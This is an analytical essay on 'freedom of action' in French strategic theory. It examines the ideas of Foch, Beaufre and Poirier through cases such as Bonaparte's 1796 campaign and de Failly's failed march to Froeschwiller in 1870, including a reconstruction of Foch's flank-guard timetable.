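# Freedom of action in French strategic theory: Foch, Beaufre and the ability to choose as a measure of power

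## What do French strategists mean by freedom of action?

In military theory, freedom of action (*liberté d'action*) is the ability of a commander, an army or a state to choose a course and carry it out despite an enemy's attempts to interfere. French strategists have treated the idea as central for more than a century. Ferdinand Foch, the staff college professor who later commanded the Allied armies in the First World War, made it a principle of war in a book of 1903. General André Beaufre went further in 1963 and defined strategy as a struggle over it, and General Lucien Poirier, a theorist of nuclear deterrence, gave it a short definition that French officers still quote. The three men did not always mean the same thing by the phrase, and how much one can claim for freedom of action depends a good deal on which meaning is used.

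### Principles of war and the defeat of 1870

A principle of war is a general rule for conducting war that a commander has to apply differently in each case. Economy of forces, for example, is the rule that a commander should divide the available means between protection, preparation and the decisive blow so that all of them contribute. The commander must still decide how many troops to assign to each task in a given situation.

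In *The Principles of War* (1920), the English translation of his 1903 book, Foch explained the idea with the example of a man shooting wildfowl. The hunter aims ahead and to the left of a bird crossing from right to left, high at a bird coming towards him and low at one flying away. His movements differ each time, but the rule is always that eye, sight and bird must lie on one straight line when the shot takes effect. He has no time to work this out, but practice has made it automatic. Foch wanted officers to apply the principles of war just as automatically.

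The current French list of principles of war has three entries, including freedom of action, and the American list has roughly three times as many. Foch ended his own list with "etc." Martin Motte, who edited Foch's two books on war as *De la guerre* (2023), notes that splitting principles lengthens a list and merging them shortens it. He compares a principle to a compass, which shows the general direction of a march while the traveller chooses the route. In the preface to the same edition, General Benoît Durieux adds that principles do more to prevent failure than to guarantee success.

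This looseness means that no single campaign can count against the rule. If a commander may apply it in whatever way fits the case, a critic can blame any defeat on bad application.

The French came to teach war in this way because they lost the war of 1870–71 to a coalition of German states under Prussia, and French officers concluded that their military education had failed them. By Foch's account, French schools had taught what could be counted or drawn on a map, such as weapons, supplies, fortification and ground. They had left out the human side of war, or had attributed it to Napoleon's genius and luck. Others held that only war could teach war. Foch countered that in 1866 Austria, which had fought as recently as 1859, lost to a Prussia that had not fought since 1815. He overstates the contrast, since Prussian troops had fought Denmark in 1864, but he was right that Prussian officers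 had prepared for command by studying past campaigns in close detail and the French had not.

France founded its staff college, the École supérieure de guerre, in 1876, although Foch dates practical teaching there only from 1882–83. Instructors taught through historical cases. They put students in the position of an operation's commander, with the same time, ground, fatigue and misunderstandings, discussed the commander's decisions, and then had the class work through the problem afresh. Foch's chapter on freedom of action follows this method. It examines two campaigns, a French success and a French disaster, and readers have to infer much of the term's meaning from them.

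### Foch, Beaufre and Poirier

Foch (1851–1929), an artillery officer, had no direct experience of combat when he began teaching at the staff college in 1895. He lectured there until 1901, turned his lectures into *Des principes de la guerre* (1903) and *De la conduite de la guerre* (1904), and directed the college from 1908 to 1911. He became commander of the Allied armies on 26 March 1918 and a marshal of France that August. Durieux traces the idea of freedom of action to Colonel Louis Maillard, who held Foch's chair before him and made it a principle in a book of 1891.

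Michael Shurkin's *Grand Strategy Is Total* (2020) recounts that Beaufre (1902–1975) served on the headquarters staff during the fall of France in 1940, worked on the staff in Indochina, led a division in Algeria and commanded the French forces in the Suez expedition of 1956. Beaufre spoke of "25 years of almost uninterrupted failures" and thought that his generation had a duty to find out why. He retired in 1961 and published his main book, *Introduction à la stratégie*, in 1963. An English edition followed in 1965.

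Poirier (1918–2013) spent most of the Second World War as a prisoner in Germany and later served in Indochina and Algeria. He helped design the French doctrine of nuclear deterrence, by which a weaker state hopes to hold off a much stronger one. Shurkin counts him and Beaufre among the four generals who shaped French nuclear strategy. *Des stratégies nucléaires* (1977) sets out his thinking on deterrence. His large theoretical work, *Éléments de stratégique* (2023), came out ten years after his death.

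### Discretion, independence and range of choice

French writers use "freedom of action" for at least three things, which need separate names. *Discretion* is the latitude a subordinate has in carrying out an order. *Independence* means that the enemy does not dictate one's actions. *Range of choice* is the set of courses of action still open. All three appear in Napoleon Bonaparte's invasion of Italy in 1796, the campaign Foch admired most.

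Foch's chapter, whose title treats freedom of action "as a function of obedience", begins with the discretion left to subordinates. On the eve of the battle of Montenotte, Bonaparte had given each of his generals a separate task. Augereau was to leave Savona at midnight and place his division in reserve behind another, and Masséna was to bring two columns up from Finale. Neither could choose his destination or time of arrival, but the troops were so scattered that Bonaparte could no longer prescribe the ways and means, so each general had to judge these for himself. Foch calls this "active obedience", and it is a modest freedom, since the subordinate chooses only how to achieve an end that his commander has set.

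When Foch writes about the enemy, he uses freedom of action in a different sense. A commander, he writes, must constantly seek to "escape [the enemy's] will" and to parry anything by which the enemy could make the plan fail. Bonaparte did this in 1796 with small detachments. He wanted to throw his main body against one part of the opposing forces at a time, so he had Cervoni face the Austrian commander Beaulieu and Sérurier face Colli, who led the Piedmontese. Each had as few troops as possible and orders to delay rather than to win. While the delay lasted, neither opponent could disturb the main attack. Foch calls such arrangements security (*sûreté*). Freedom of action in this sense depends on both sides, so nobody can judge how much an army has by looking at that army alone. Foch extends the idea to the end of a war, when the victor is free to exact what he wants and the loser has to grant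 it.

Foch mentions range of choice almost in passing, when he describes Bonaparte's position before the fighting. The army was concentrated along the coast between Savona and Finale, with three advance guards sent forward to Voltri, Montenegino and Ormea. For Foch, these three positions amounted to "the possibility of acting in three directions". This possibility was valuable even if Bonaparte did not use all three, because he could still decide where to act.

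The three go together in a well-run campaign, which is probably why Foch saw no need to separate them. When a campaign goes wrong they no longer do, and his own example of failure shows how.

In August 1870 General de Failly commanded the French Fifth Corps around Sarreguemines, near the German frontier. On the evening of the 4th he received an order to concentrate at Bitche, and a day later another to join Marshal MacMahon's army at Reichshoffen as soon as possible. He had three days to cover thirty-three miles in all. Three roads led to Bitche, and the enemy blocked none of them. De Failly nevertheless left troops behind to guard Sarreguemines, Rohrbach and Bitche against attacks that did not come. He sent one division ahead on the 6th. It stopped at every crossroads to search the country, took nine and a half hours to cover fourteen miles, and arrived after MacMahon had lost the battle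 of Froeschwiller. Foch writes that the corps should have marched in spite of the enemy, and that "they did not march on even in his absence".

Foch overstates his case slightly. He says that the corps met no enemy at all, yet in his own narrative Prussian patrols exchange shots with French skirmishers, a Prussian cavalry regiment comes close to Rohrbach before turning back, and cavalry cut the railway at Bliesbrücken. He also blames the corps for the lost battle, but he can only guess what its arrival would have changed. Neither point excuses de Failly. He had a choice of roads, and he used more discretion than his orders gave him, deciding for himself which places needed a garrison. But he lacked independence, because rumours of the Prussians determined where his troops went and how fast.

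Conversely, if two of the three roads to Bitche had been impassable and a strong flank guard had covered the third, the corps would have had hardly any choice, but it would have arrived on time.

An army can also lose its range of choice without any action by the enemy. Shurkin describes how Beaufre, as a staff officer in Paris in the late 1930s, saw that the French army was large and well equipped but could fight only a total war, after full national mobilisation. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland and later moved against Czechoslovakia, the French government had to choose between total war and doing nothing. A small force able to move quickly would have given it an option in between, but France had never built one.

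A statement that "the army" has freedom of action is incomplete unless it specifies the level of command, because more choice at the top may well require less further down. Bonaparte could act in three directions because Cervoni, Sérurier and the others each stayed where he had put them and did one job. In Foch's army, only the commander-in-chief practises strategy in the full sense, and everyone below begins by obeying.

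### Poirier's definition

Poirier wrote that freedom of action is "la liberté de choisir, donc de décider" (the freedom to choose, and hence to decide). General Martial de Braquilanges quotes this definition in *De la pérennité des principes de guerre*, a Theatrum Belli essay on whether the old principles of war still hold. He attributes it to Poirier's article "La guerre du Golfe dans la généalogie de la stratégie", in *La guerre du Golfe* (1991), a special issue of the journal *Stratégique* on the Gulf War.

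The phrase is attractively short, but it leaves out two things that Foch thought essential, the enemy and the carrying out of the decision. Read plainly, the word "hence" means that the power to decide follows from the range of choice. De Failly's case is hard to square with that reading, because he had choices but decided out of fear of the enemy. It seems fair to reply that a general in that state of mind was not free to choose in the first place. But that reply makes independence part of the meaning of "free", so counting the options open to an army will no longer show how free it is.

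Braquilanges moves between the senses within a few lines. He quotes Poirier on choosing, then turns to freedom of movement, freedom from one's own constraints, such as supply and morale, and from those of the terrain, freedom from what the adversary tries to impose, and finally keeping the initiative. This matters little to a serving officer, since all of these are worth having. It is a bigger problem for anyone trying to establish which of two sides has more freedom of action, because a side may be ahead in one sense and behind in another.

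Elsewhere Poirier also considers the enemy. In *Le stratège et l'espace* (1984), he writes that strategic action aims to produce psychological effects that force the opposing political leaders into decisions that suit one's own ends. On this account, a beaten government still decides, but no longer freely. In a definition of strategy that Arnaud Blin and Gérard Chaliand quote in Theatrum Belli's *A LIRE : Dictionnaire de stratégie*, Poirier speaks of freedoms of action in the plural, with one side's opposed to the other's, and ties them to the political projects they serve.

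That last definition also raises a disagreement with Beaufre, who reduces the contest of wills between two opponents to a struggle for freedom of action. For him, the side that keeps its own freedom and takes away the other's has won what matters. Poirier describes strategy as a system of three contests, of forces, freedoms of action and wills, and does not reduce any of them to another. If Beaufre is right, one could in principle compare an army, a guerrilla movement and a nuclear state by asking what each can still choose. On Poirier's account, that comparison would leave out part of what makes each of them strong.

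## Why did Foch make freedom of action a principle of war?

Foch wrote about freedom of action sixty years before Beaufre reduced strategy to a struggle for it. He first used the idea to explain how divisions marching by different roads can reach the same battlefield on the same day while an enemy tries to stop them. Within a few pages he widened this explanation into a rule for the whole of war and a description of victory. The early steps of his argument are stronger than the later ones.

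### Four principles and an "etc."

In his first chapter Foch lists economy of forces, freedom of action, free disposal of forces and security, and then adds "etc." Free disposal of forces means that a commander can use his troops where, when and how he wants once they have arrived. The four principles depend on one another. Economy of forces sets the aim of being stronger than the enemy at the point that matters. Freedom of action gets the troops to that point, free disposal lets the commander use them there, and security makes both possible.

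The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart was harsher. In a 1931 biography, he treated the vague list and its "etc." as a sign that Foch was a weak thinker. Martin Motte replies, in his introduction to the 2023 edition of Foch, that a closed list would have been useless to the officers Foch was teaching, who would have to show initiative in situations that were always new. This is a good defence of the open ending, but a weaker one of the entries themselves, which Foch does not define where he lists them. He does not explain what he means by freedom of action until the fourth chapter.

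Later writers have changed Foch's list in different ways. French officers now associate him with three principles: economy of force, concentration of efforts and liberty of action. Shurkin (2020), in *Modern War for Romantics*, calls this a distillation and counts six: economy of force, liberty of action, intellectual discipline, security, strategic surprise and the decisive attack. His six are closer to the chapter headings of Foch's book than to Foch's own list. Neither version includes free disposal of forces.

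Freedom of action was not an obvious choice for a list of principles of war. The list the British army adopted in 1920, reproduced in *The Origins and Adaptations of the Principles of War* (Alger, 1975), has eight entries, including security, economy of force and co-operation, but not freedom of action. It is also missing from the three principles that Patrick MacDougall drew in 1856 from the writings of Jomini, the best-known interpreter of Napoleon's campaigns. MacDougall told commanders to mass their troops against fractions of the enemy, to threaten his communications without exposing their own, and to operate on interior lines, which means keeping their forces closer together than the enemy's. These writers could also study Napoleon's campaigns, but they arrived at different principles from Foch's.

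Foch inherited the principle from Colonel Maillard. According to General Durieux's preface to the 2023 edition of Foch, Maillard regarded security as the main means of obtaining freedom of action and put economy of forces beside it as a second principle. Foch had Maillard's book to hand when he prepared his lectures. He also knew the lectures of Colonel Guillaume Bonnal, who held the chair of general tactics until 1895 and stressed economy of forces. (Bonnal then enrolled as a student under the man who had replaced him, which Durieux suspects was awkward for Foch.)

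Durieux concludes that the principles people credit to Foch are really Maillard's. He is probably right about the bare principle of freedom of action. But Maillard, in Durieux's summary, set his two principles side by side, whereas Foch deduced one from the other. That deduction, which fills the opening pages of Foch's fourth chapter, may well be his own contribution.

### Why an army needs freedom in order to obey

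The deduction starts from a 1799 conversation between Bonaparte and General Moreau, who had just returned from a defeat in Italy. Moreau said that large numbers always beat small ones. Bonaparte agreed, although he had often beaten large armies with small ones. He explained that he would attack one wing of the enemy with his whole force, then use the resulting disorder to attack another part, again with everything he had, so that he outnumbered the enemy at each point where he fought.

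An army that wants to fight like this has to split up. The main body waits for the decisive blow while advance guards hold the enemy off or pin him down, and all the parts must stay in touch so they can strike together. In his preface, Foch admits that this can look contradictory, because troops must disperse to march and scout but concentrate to fight. Freedom of action allows them to do both. In the third edition of the French original, *Des principes de la guerre*, Foch (1911) calls it the "corollaire immédiat" of economy of forces, meaning that it follows directly. The English translation has "next corollary", which sounds more like the next item in a list.

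Foch first argues that massed armies need common action. He adopts the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's condition that forces must unite in time and space. So no unit may go where it likes or arrive when it likes, nor may it seek out the enemy and fight him on its own account, "even should the undertaking be a successful one". A general who wins a battle his commander did not want has still failed, because his troops were missing from the battle his commander was trying to fight.

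Common action in turn makes every unit a subordinate one. In 1796 the advance guards served the main body, but the main body's divisions also had a programme that Bonaparte had fixed in advance. Forces had since grown from a few divisions to several corps in 1806 and several armies in 1870, and Foch expected groups of armies in the next war. Each enlargement added more subordinate generals. He compares the whole force to an orchestra in which the commander-in-chief composes and conducts and everyone else plays a part.

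Foch then introduces the enemy by quoting Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff. Moltke observed that planners in peacetime can weigh their arrangements at leisure and expect them to work, but in war "our will soon meets the independent will of the adversary". Even a willing general with orders to reach Montenotte can obey only if the enemy is unable to stop him, so he has to protect his ability to act.

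The French chapter title, "Liberté d'action pour obéir" (freedom of action in order to obey), states the conclusion directly. The idea sounds odd because people usually think of obedience as giving up freedom. The English title's phrase "function of obedience" loses the sense of purpose and could even suggest that a subordinate earns freedom by obeying.

The argument holds up well as an account of how large armies work, but it is weakened because Foch treats two reasons for a subordinate's freedom as one. One reason is the enemy, and the other is the army's size. Foch writes that the larger and more scattered an army is, the less its commander can prescribe, as on the eve of Montenotte. This would be true even without an enemy. A column commander on a peacetime exercise who finds a bridge down also needs permission to take another road.

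In the previous section's terms, subordinates need discretion because armies are large, and an army needs independence because it faces an enemy. A superior can grant discretion by wording an order loosely, which means giving up only some control. But an army has to use troops to win independence from the enemy, and those troops are then unavailable for the main attack.

### Active obedience

Foch sets two conditions for the parts of an army to arrive together. The first is *discipline intellectuelle*, by which every subordinate knows the result the commander wants and accepts it as binding. The second is an intelligent and active discipline, or initiative, by which the subordinate keeps the power to work towards that result. He must make the best use of his means in circumstances of which he is "the only judge". Foch contrasts this active obedience with the passive kind that absolute monarchies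 had favoured. He says silence and unthinking execution may be enough for the rank and file, although even they would do better to understand their orders.

For Foch, a disciplined commander adopts his superior's purpose as his own and looks for a way to achieve it. Committing no offence does not make an officer disciplined, and Foch scorns those who carry out an order only as far as they find it fair or convenient, or who keep quiet to avoid responsibility. He therefore considers a lazy mind as undisciplined as a rebellious one, and does not accept ignorance as an excuse, since any officer can study. He counts de Failly, whose corps arrived too late in 1870, as having disobeyed, even though de Failly never refused an order.

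Shurkin sees in these pages an early form of what Americans call mission command and the French army calls subsidiarity. A commander tells his subordinates what he intends to achieve and leaves them to work out how. The comparison is fair to Foch's method, but Foch devotes much of his attention to the danger of an officer who thinks he knows better than his chief.

Only the subordinate can judge his circumstances, but he must not let private views guide him, "however sound they may appear to be". The two are hard to separate, because any judgement about circumstances is partly a private view. Under Foch's test, a town or crossroads on the route matters only in so far as it helps or hampers the march the commander has ordered. This works well as long as the order still makes sense. It is much less useful to an officer who can see that headquarters based the order on false information, as often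 happens in war.

Foch had taught active obedience for six years, but he did not always practise it himself. On 20 August 1914, as Shurkin recounts, he attacked the German positions at Morhange, in Lorraine, although he had orders to hold.

### From a subordinate's freedom to a definition of victory

So far, a general needs freedom of action to carry out his orders. Foch then says the idea can be generalised, as economy of forces had been, until it becomes fundamental to all acts of war. He supports this with the maxim that the art of war is the art of keeping one's freedom of action, which he credits to the Greek soldier and historian Xenophon.

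Foch uses the maxim twice in three pages, with different wording. He writes "garder sa liberté d'action" (to keep one's freedom of action) when discussing how to carry out an order, but only "garder sa liberté" (to keep one's freedom) when he comes to war as a whole. The English translation has "freedom of action" in both places, so its readers cannot see that Foch dropped "d'action" when he widened the claim.

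Foch widens the idea by arguing that, in both the means of war and operations, the constant concern is to stay free, such as free to go to Montenotte, to remain there, or to operate against Ceva. At the end of a war, in his view, the only difference between victor and vanquished is that the victor is free to dictate terms and the vanquished has to grant them. He concludes that a commander must protect his freedom from the outset if he wants to finish "free; that is, victorious".

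The freedom in question has grown from a divisional general's ability to complete a march under orders into the ability of an army, and the state behind it, to dictate terms. The argument about obedience does not clearly extend to this broader freedom, because the composer in Foch's orchestra analogy has nobody to obey.

Foch's other statements partly resolve this problem. In a passage that Dupas quotes in *FOCH : (re) lecture*, an undated French staff-college paper, Foch held that politics determines the final objective of a war. The commander-in-chief is therefore also carrying out a purpose that others have given him, and he needs freedom from the enemy for the same reason as his subordinates. But this reasoning does not extend to the government. A state that imposes peace terms is not obeying an order, so its freedom must matter for some other reason.

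### If victory is freedom, does freedom explain victory?

Taken literally, Foch's definition makes his principle empty. If "victorious" means "free", advising a commander to keep his freedom in order to win is just advising him to win. He could learn nothing from that advice, and no campaign could contradict it.

Foch's own sentence suggests a better reading, because it distinguishes the beginning of an operation from its end. The commander protects his freedom at the start so that he will be free when the operation is over. The first freedom is the ability to carry out one's own plan during a campaign, and the second is the ability to impose terms afterwards. The history of wars could support or undermine the claim that the first leads to the second.

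The opening of the First World War offers some support for Foch's principle. Colonel de Grandmaison, a former student of Foch, thought that the detachments which protect an army on the march wasted time and strength. According to Motte's summary in the 2023 edition of Foch, Grandmaison preferred to throw all his forces at the enemy from the outset, even at the expense of security. The French army went to war in 1914 with a doctrine of this kind, and Dupas connects it with the slaughter at Morhange, Charleroi and Arlon. This is roughly what one would expect from Foch's principle, but it is weak evidence, since machine guns and artillery would have cut down such attacks even if every flank had been well guarded. Foch also bears some of the blame, because he taught his students to believe in the offensive.

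The last year of the same war fits Foch's principle less well. In the spring of 1918 the Germans chose where to attack, and the Allies under Foch tried to hold but failed on the Chemin des Dames. The Germans had more freedom of action in those months, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, yet in November they had to accept the Allies' terms.

A defender of Foch can reply that the Allies won only after they had recovered their freedom of action in the summer. Shurkin describes how Foch moved divisions up and down the front by rail and truck, denied the Germans freedom of action and convinced their commanders that it was futile to go on. This supports a weaker version of the principle, in which a side must have freedom of action during the decisive fighting but can survive losing much of it earlier. Liddell Hart, whom Dupas quotes, thought that Foch's theories became workable only when the Allies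 had more men and material. If so, the Allies' freedom of action was partly a product of their strength, and it cannot independently explain why they won.

A different difficulty is that an army may be able to go where it wants and still be unable to make the other side concede anything. In September 1812, during his invasion of Russia, Napoleon reached Moscow as he had intended, even though a Russian army had fought a great battle to stop him. He then waited there for the Tsar to negotiate, but the Tsar did not.

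Foch gives another explanation of victory in the same book. In the first chapter he calls defeat "a purely moral result", a mood of discouragement and terror that the victor creates in the loser through battle. The most important part of the battle is the decisive attack, which Shurkin quotes Foch as calling the one act "from which one expects a result". Freedom of action contributes indirectly, by putting the main body in a position to make that attack.

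This removes the circularity. Freedom of action now explains how an army gets to fight the battle it had planned, superior numbers at the chosen point and the shock they produce explain why it wins, and the freedom to dictate terms describes what it has won. Each claim is reasonable, but together they give the principle a more modest place than the maxim does, which is meant to sum up the art of war "in the last resort". An army could keep its freedom of action and still win nothing because it never struck. Foch would have agreed, since he insisted in his 1905 foreword to the second edition that a passive defence cannot escape defeat.

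### Is the chapter only about initiative?

Dupas believes that Foch wrote his fourth chapter to encourage subordinates to use their initiative, and that the French army has misunderstood it. Officers learn "liberté d'action" as one of Foch's three principles and take it to mean staying out of reach of the enemy's will.

Dupas finds the modern meaning in other parts of the book. In one, on the free disposal of forces, Foch says that security must go on protecting troops after they reach the battlefield, so that the commander can use them as he wishes. In another, he distinguishes material security, which lets an army avoid blows it cannot or does not want to return, from tactical security, which protects its freedom of action so that it can act with certainty whatever the enemy does. Dupas equates tactical security with what French doctrine now calls freedom of action.

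Much in the chapter supports this. Its title is about obeying. Foch opens it with Napoleon's reprimand to an officer who had been ordered to march on Cairo and had not moved, and he closes it by saying that the Fifth Corps could have arrived in time if it had complied with discipline. The sentences Dupas quotes, on understanding a superior's thought and then choosing the means, are central to Foch's case for active obedience.

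But Dupas leaves out what comes next. Foch first uses the maxim about keeping one's freedom of action to explain how anyone can carry out an order "in spite of the enemy". Two pages later he extends it to all acts of war and tells commanders that they must constantly seek to escape the enemy's will, which is almost exactly how Dupas describes the modern sense. The meaning the French army adopted was therefore already in the fourth chapter, before the chapters on security, although the army had to forget the argument about obedience that leads up to it.

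If freedom of action means initiative, an officer should give his subordinates shorter orders and train them to think, whereas if it means independence from the enemy, he has to detach troops to watch the roads and delay any enemy advancing along them. Foch wanted both, but according to Dupas he devoted half of his book to security.

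## How does an army keep its freedom of action in the field?

Foch's practical answer is security, which means using detachments to delay an enemy while the main force carries on with its plan. Arithmetic largely determines how many troops to detach and how long they must hold out, and Foch works through it for the corps that General de Failly failed to bring to the battle of Froeschwiller in August 1870.

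### The road to Bitche

On the evening of 4 August, one of de Failly's three divisions, under General Guyot de Lespart, was at Bitche. The other two were around Sarreguemines, 18 miles away by the direct road. Headquarters at Metz had just heard of a French defeat at Wissembourg, expected the Germans to invade Alsace in strength, and ordered de Failly to gather all his forces at Bitche.

Goze's division set out that evening, covered four miles and camped close to the frontier. The next day it marched fourteen miles without an advance guard or a flank guard. The march took all day, and the men were exhausted when they stopped two miles short of Bitche. The other division split up. Maussion's brigade reached Rohrbach at noon on the 5th and found the inhabitants alarmed because a Prussian cavalry regiment had come near the evening before. A report soon came in of enemy cavalry and infantry.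 French skirmishers opened fire, then discovered they were shooting at their own lancers and a party of French infantry. The brigade stayed there under arms overnight. Lapasset's brigade stayed at Sarreguemines, waiting for another corps to relieve it. By nightfall the Fifth Corps was spread over 22 miles.

At eight that evening Marshal MacMahon telegraphed de Failly to come to Reichshoffen with his whole corps as soon as possible, and said he expected him the next day. De Failly replied at three in the morning that he could send only Lespart's division. Rumours from frightened peasants delayed its departure until half past seven. The men could hear the guns and grew impatient with the halts at every crossroads. At five in the afternoon they came over the heights above Niederbronn and saw MacMahon's beaten army streaming through the town. Their arrival at least stopped the Prussian pursuit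 there. One of the division's two brigades then retreated nearly sixty miles in thirty-six hours.

Foch was especially scornful of the phrase "the gap of Rohrbach" in the corps's reports, because it implied that the gap itself needed a garrison. He argued that a road is dangerous only if the enemy is near enough to use it. Maussion's brigade took up four or five miles of road on the march. If there was no enemy within that distance of Rohrbach, the brigade could have marched straight through. If there was none within thirteen miles, it had nothing to fear all day, but nobody sent cavalry far enough to find out.

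### A timetable for a ten-mile column

Foch then puts his students in de Failly's place at Sarreguemines on the evening of the 4th, with the same order. Three roads lead to Bitche. The direct one is 18 miles long, but it runs so near the frontier that nothing could protect a corps marching along it. The wagons can take the longest, which is 30 miles. The fighting troops take the middle road of 24 miles and cover the first part that evening, which leaves 15 miles for the next day.

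An army corps on a single road is ten miles long and, at two and a half miles an hour, takes four hours to pass any point. If the head of the column leaves Kalhausen at five in the morning, it reaches Bitche at a quarter past eleven. The rear arrives at a quarter past three, or an hour later if the troops take a long halt. During that time, an enemy coming down a side road from the frontier could strike the column in the flank and force it to stop and fight.

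Foch therefore puts a flank guard of one infantry brigade, three batteries and a cavalry regiment between the column and the frontier. The cavalry rides ahead to look for the enemy, while the infantry and guns move from one road junction to the next as the column advances. They can leave each junction before the whole column has gone by, as soon as the part still to pass is no longer than the distance an enemy would have to march from the junction to reach the column.

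Rohrbach, for example, is five miles from Rahling, a village on the column's road. The head of the column passes Rahling at half past six, so the flank guard has to be at Rohrbach by then. At half past eight five miles of column are still to come. An enemy who reached Rohrbach at that moment would need two hours to get to Rahling and would find the road empty, so the flank guard can go. Cavalry can release it even sooner. Bettwiller lies two and a half miles beyond Rohrbach, and if a patrol finds no enemy there at half past seven, none can be at Rohrbach before half past eight. Foch lets the flank guard leave at half past seven, which ignores the time the patrol's messenger needs to ride back. (The English translation prints Rahling for Rohrbach at the key point and later turns "after eight o'clock" into a march of eight hours. The calculation works only in Foch's French text.)

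Foch gives no formula, but his figures fit a simple one. Call the length of the column L, the distance from the junction to the column's road d, the further distance over which cavalry has found no enemy s, and the marching speed of both sides v. Counting from the moment the head of the column passes, the flank guard must hold the junction for

(L − d − s) / v

At Rohrbach this is (10 − 5 − 2.5) / 2.5, or one hour. Each mile of country that the cavalry confirms is clear frees the brigade 24 minutes earlier, so good information partly replaces troops. If d + s is at least L, nobody needs to hold the junction. Maussion would have been in that position at Rohrbach if his cavalry had found the next five miles clear.

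### When an enemy does appear

No German force in the area on 5 August was large enough to test this plan, so Foch invents one. He imagines a division that sets out at five in the morning from Alt-Altheim, across the frontier, to keep the Fifth Corps away from Alsace. Unopposed, it would reach the column's road at Enchenberg between ten and half past ten, while the French were still marching through.

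The French cavalry meets it first and makes its infantry deploy, which delays its arrival at Bettwiller until after eight. By then the flank guard has moved from Rohrbach to Petit-Rederching, on the road from Bettwiller to Enchenberg. The rear of the corps will clear Enchenberg at one o'clock. Petit-Rederching is an hour and a half's march away, so the brigade has to hold there until half past eleven. If it can't, it can fall back to Heiligenbronn, half an hour from the road, and hold there until half past twelve.

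The force only has to delay the Germans, not defeat them. Foch puts one regiment and the guns on a front of about a mile and keeps the other regiment back to occupy a second position. He relies on the long range of modern weapons to make an attacker leave the road and deploy far away, and on their rate of fire to let quite small numbers achieve this. The German division needs until half past ten to close up at Bettwiller. Foch reckons it cannot take the first position before half past eleven or attack Heiligenbronn before one, by which time the corps has gone.

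Foch's plan has less margin for error than it seems to. He has the rear of the corps clearing Enchenberg at half past one in one chapter and at one o'clock in the next. If half past one is right, the brigade would have to hold Petit-Rederching until noon, half an hour longer than Foch is sure it can. The plan still works because there is a second position to fall back on. With only one line of defence, the half-hour discrepancy in his figures could have made it fail.

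Lespart's division was already at Bitche, so four brigades had to make the march, and Foch takes one of them for the flank guard. This delays the enemy's arrival at Enchenberg by about three hours. De Failly organised no proper protection and still lost the use of far more troops, because he left four of his six brigades behind on the 6th. Foch slightly understates how much the flank guard would have weakened the corps. A brigade that had fought a division until dark on the 5th would have been in poor shape to march to a battle the next morning, yet he maintains that the corps would have arrived even if the enemy had intervened.

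### What hindsight can prove

The reconstruction is fair to de Failly in one important way, because Foch knew that no German division was coming but planned as if one might be. His timetable shows that a commander with de Failly's roads and troops could have obeyed the order without knowing where the enemy was.

But Foch also chose the enemy, a single division coming by one road, at a convenient hour, through wooded country that favoured the defence. He admits that on open ground the Germans could have feinted on one road and taken another, and that after a night march they might have reached Rohrbach first.

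Foch is less fair about time. He says de Failly had three days, although the first order arrived on the evening of the first day and MacMahon sent his telegram at eight on the evening of the second. On Foch's plan, Lespart's division would have marched the nine miles from Bitche to Philippsbourg after that telegram arrived. At Foch's pace, it would have got there around midnight and set off again at six the next morning. Soldiers can do this, but Foch does not mention the night march.

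Foch also wrote knowing the date of the battle. Porte writes in *La bataille de Reichschoffen (ou de Froeschwiller)* that neither high command wanted to fight on 6 August, and that both expected a battle a day or two later. According to Chemins de mémoire (2019), MacMahon, poorly informed by his cavalry, still thought on the 5th that he had time to receive reinforcements. If the armies had fought on the 7th, de Failly's own arrangements would have put Lespart's division on the field and Goze's within six miles of it, and he would have looked slow rather than disastrous. This does not excuse him for the last day, since MacMahon had told him plainly when he was expected. De Failly published his own account of the marches, *Campagne de 1870*, in Brussels in 1871, but Foch does not discuss it in his chapter.

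Foch claims that MacMahon lost the battle because the Fifth Corps was absent, which is plausible but remains a guess. Foch's timetable shows that the corps could have reached Reichshoffen between half past eight and half past one. The battle began at about seven and, in Porte's account, turned against the French only in the early afternoon. MacMahon could put little more than three divisions into it, some 40,000 to 45,000 men against 60,000 to 70,000, so three more divisions would have nearly doubled his force. One German officer later admitted that his side had come very close to losing. But Porte also blames poor communication between the French generals, the skilful German use of artillery, and MacMahon's failure to decide in time whether to attack or retreat, and fresh troops would not have fixed any of these.

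The start of the battle also fits poorly with Foch's teaching that a subordinate must not seek a fight on his own account, even if he wins. A German brigade commander and a chief of staff started the battle by launching a reconnaissance in force at dawn, against the wishes of their high command, and the Germans won.

### Material and tactical security

The same flank guard shows how Foch's two kinds of security, material and tactical, depend on each other. Material security protects troops from enemy attack while they rest or march, and tactical security leaves them free to carry out their orders.

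In Foch's plan for the night of the 4th, the brigade at Woelfling posts companies on the roads in front of it. If the enemy comes, these outposts give the brigade time to leave its billets and form up, which is material security. The brigade gives the corps behind it both kinds of security by sheltering the men from attack and keeping the road to Bitche open. Each layer needs enough time, space and power to resist.

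The Fifth Corps lost both kinds at Beaumont on 30 August 1870. It had set no outposts, so the Germans could fire into its camp, and it had no covering force further out, so it had to fight where it stood instead of crossing the Meuse as ordered. Lespart's division failed less obviously on 6 August. Nobody attacked it, but it had so little protection against material surprise that it searched every side road and arrived too late to be of use.

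Sometimes a commander has to give up the safety of some troops to preserve the freedom of action of the larger force. At Petit-Rederching, a brigade serving as flank guard stands under fire for hours so that the corps can keep marching.

### Can an attack do the same job?

Foch thought that protecting an army could mean attacking. If the enemy reached a junction before the flank guard, the guard could delay him only by attacking him. Foch's example is General von Kettler, who commanded a German brigade near Dijon in January 1871. A German army under General von Manteuffel was moving against General Bourbaki's French army. Garibaldi, who was fighting for France, was at Dijon on Manteuffel's flank with between 30,000 and 50,000 men. Kettler had 4,000 rifles and two batteries, and was ordered to take Dijon or at least pin down the troops there.

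Kettler attacked on 21 January and failed, losing 19 officers and 322 men. Two days later he attacked and failed again, losing another 16 officers and 362 men as well as a flag. In the two attacks he lost nearly a fifth of his force. But Garibaldi concluded that he was facing a large army and stayed in Dijon, as Kettler's superiors needed him to, while Manteuffel went on to defeat Bourbaki's army.

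Colonel de Grandmaison made attack the general rule. In February 1911 he gave two lectures to officers of the army staff on "the notion of security" and the engagement of large units, published as *Deux conférences faites aux officiers de l'État-major de l'armée*. He thought that a violent attack protects the attacker, because the enemy has to spend his strength parrying and has none left to threaten a flank. This view spread. Dupas quotes Liddell Hart's remark that Foch's teaching came to seem old-fashioned and that officers took his stress on security for a lack of faith in the French soldier. The regulations in force before the war required troops to press every attack home with the bayonet and accepted that this would mean "sanglants sacrifices" (bloody sacrifices).

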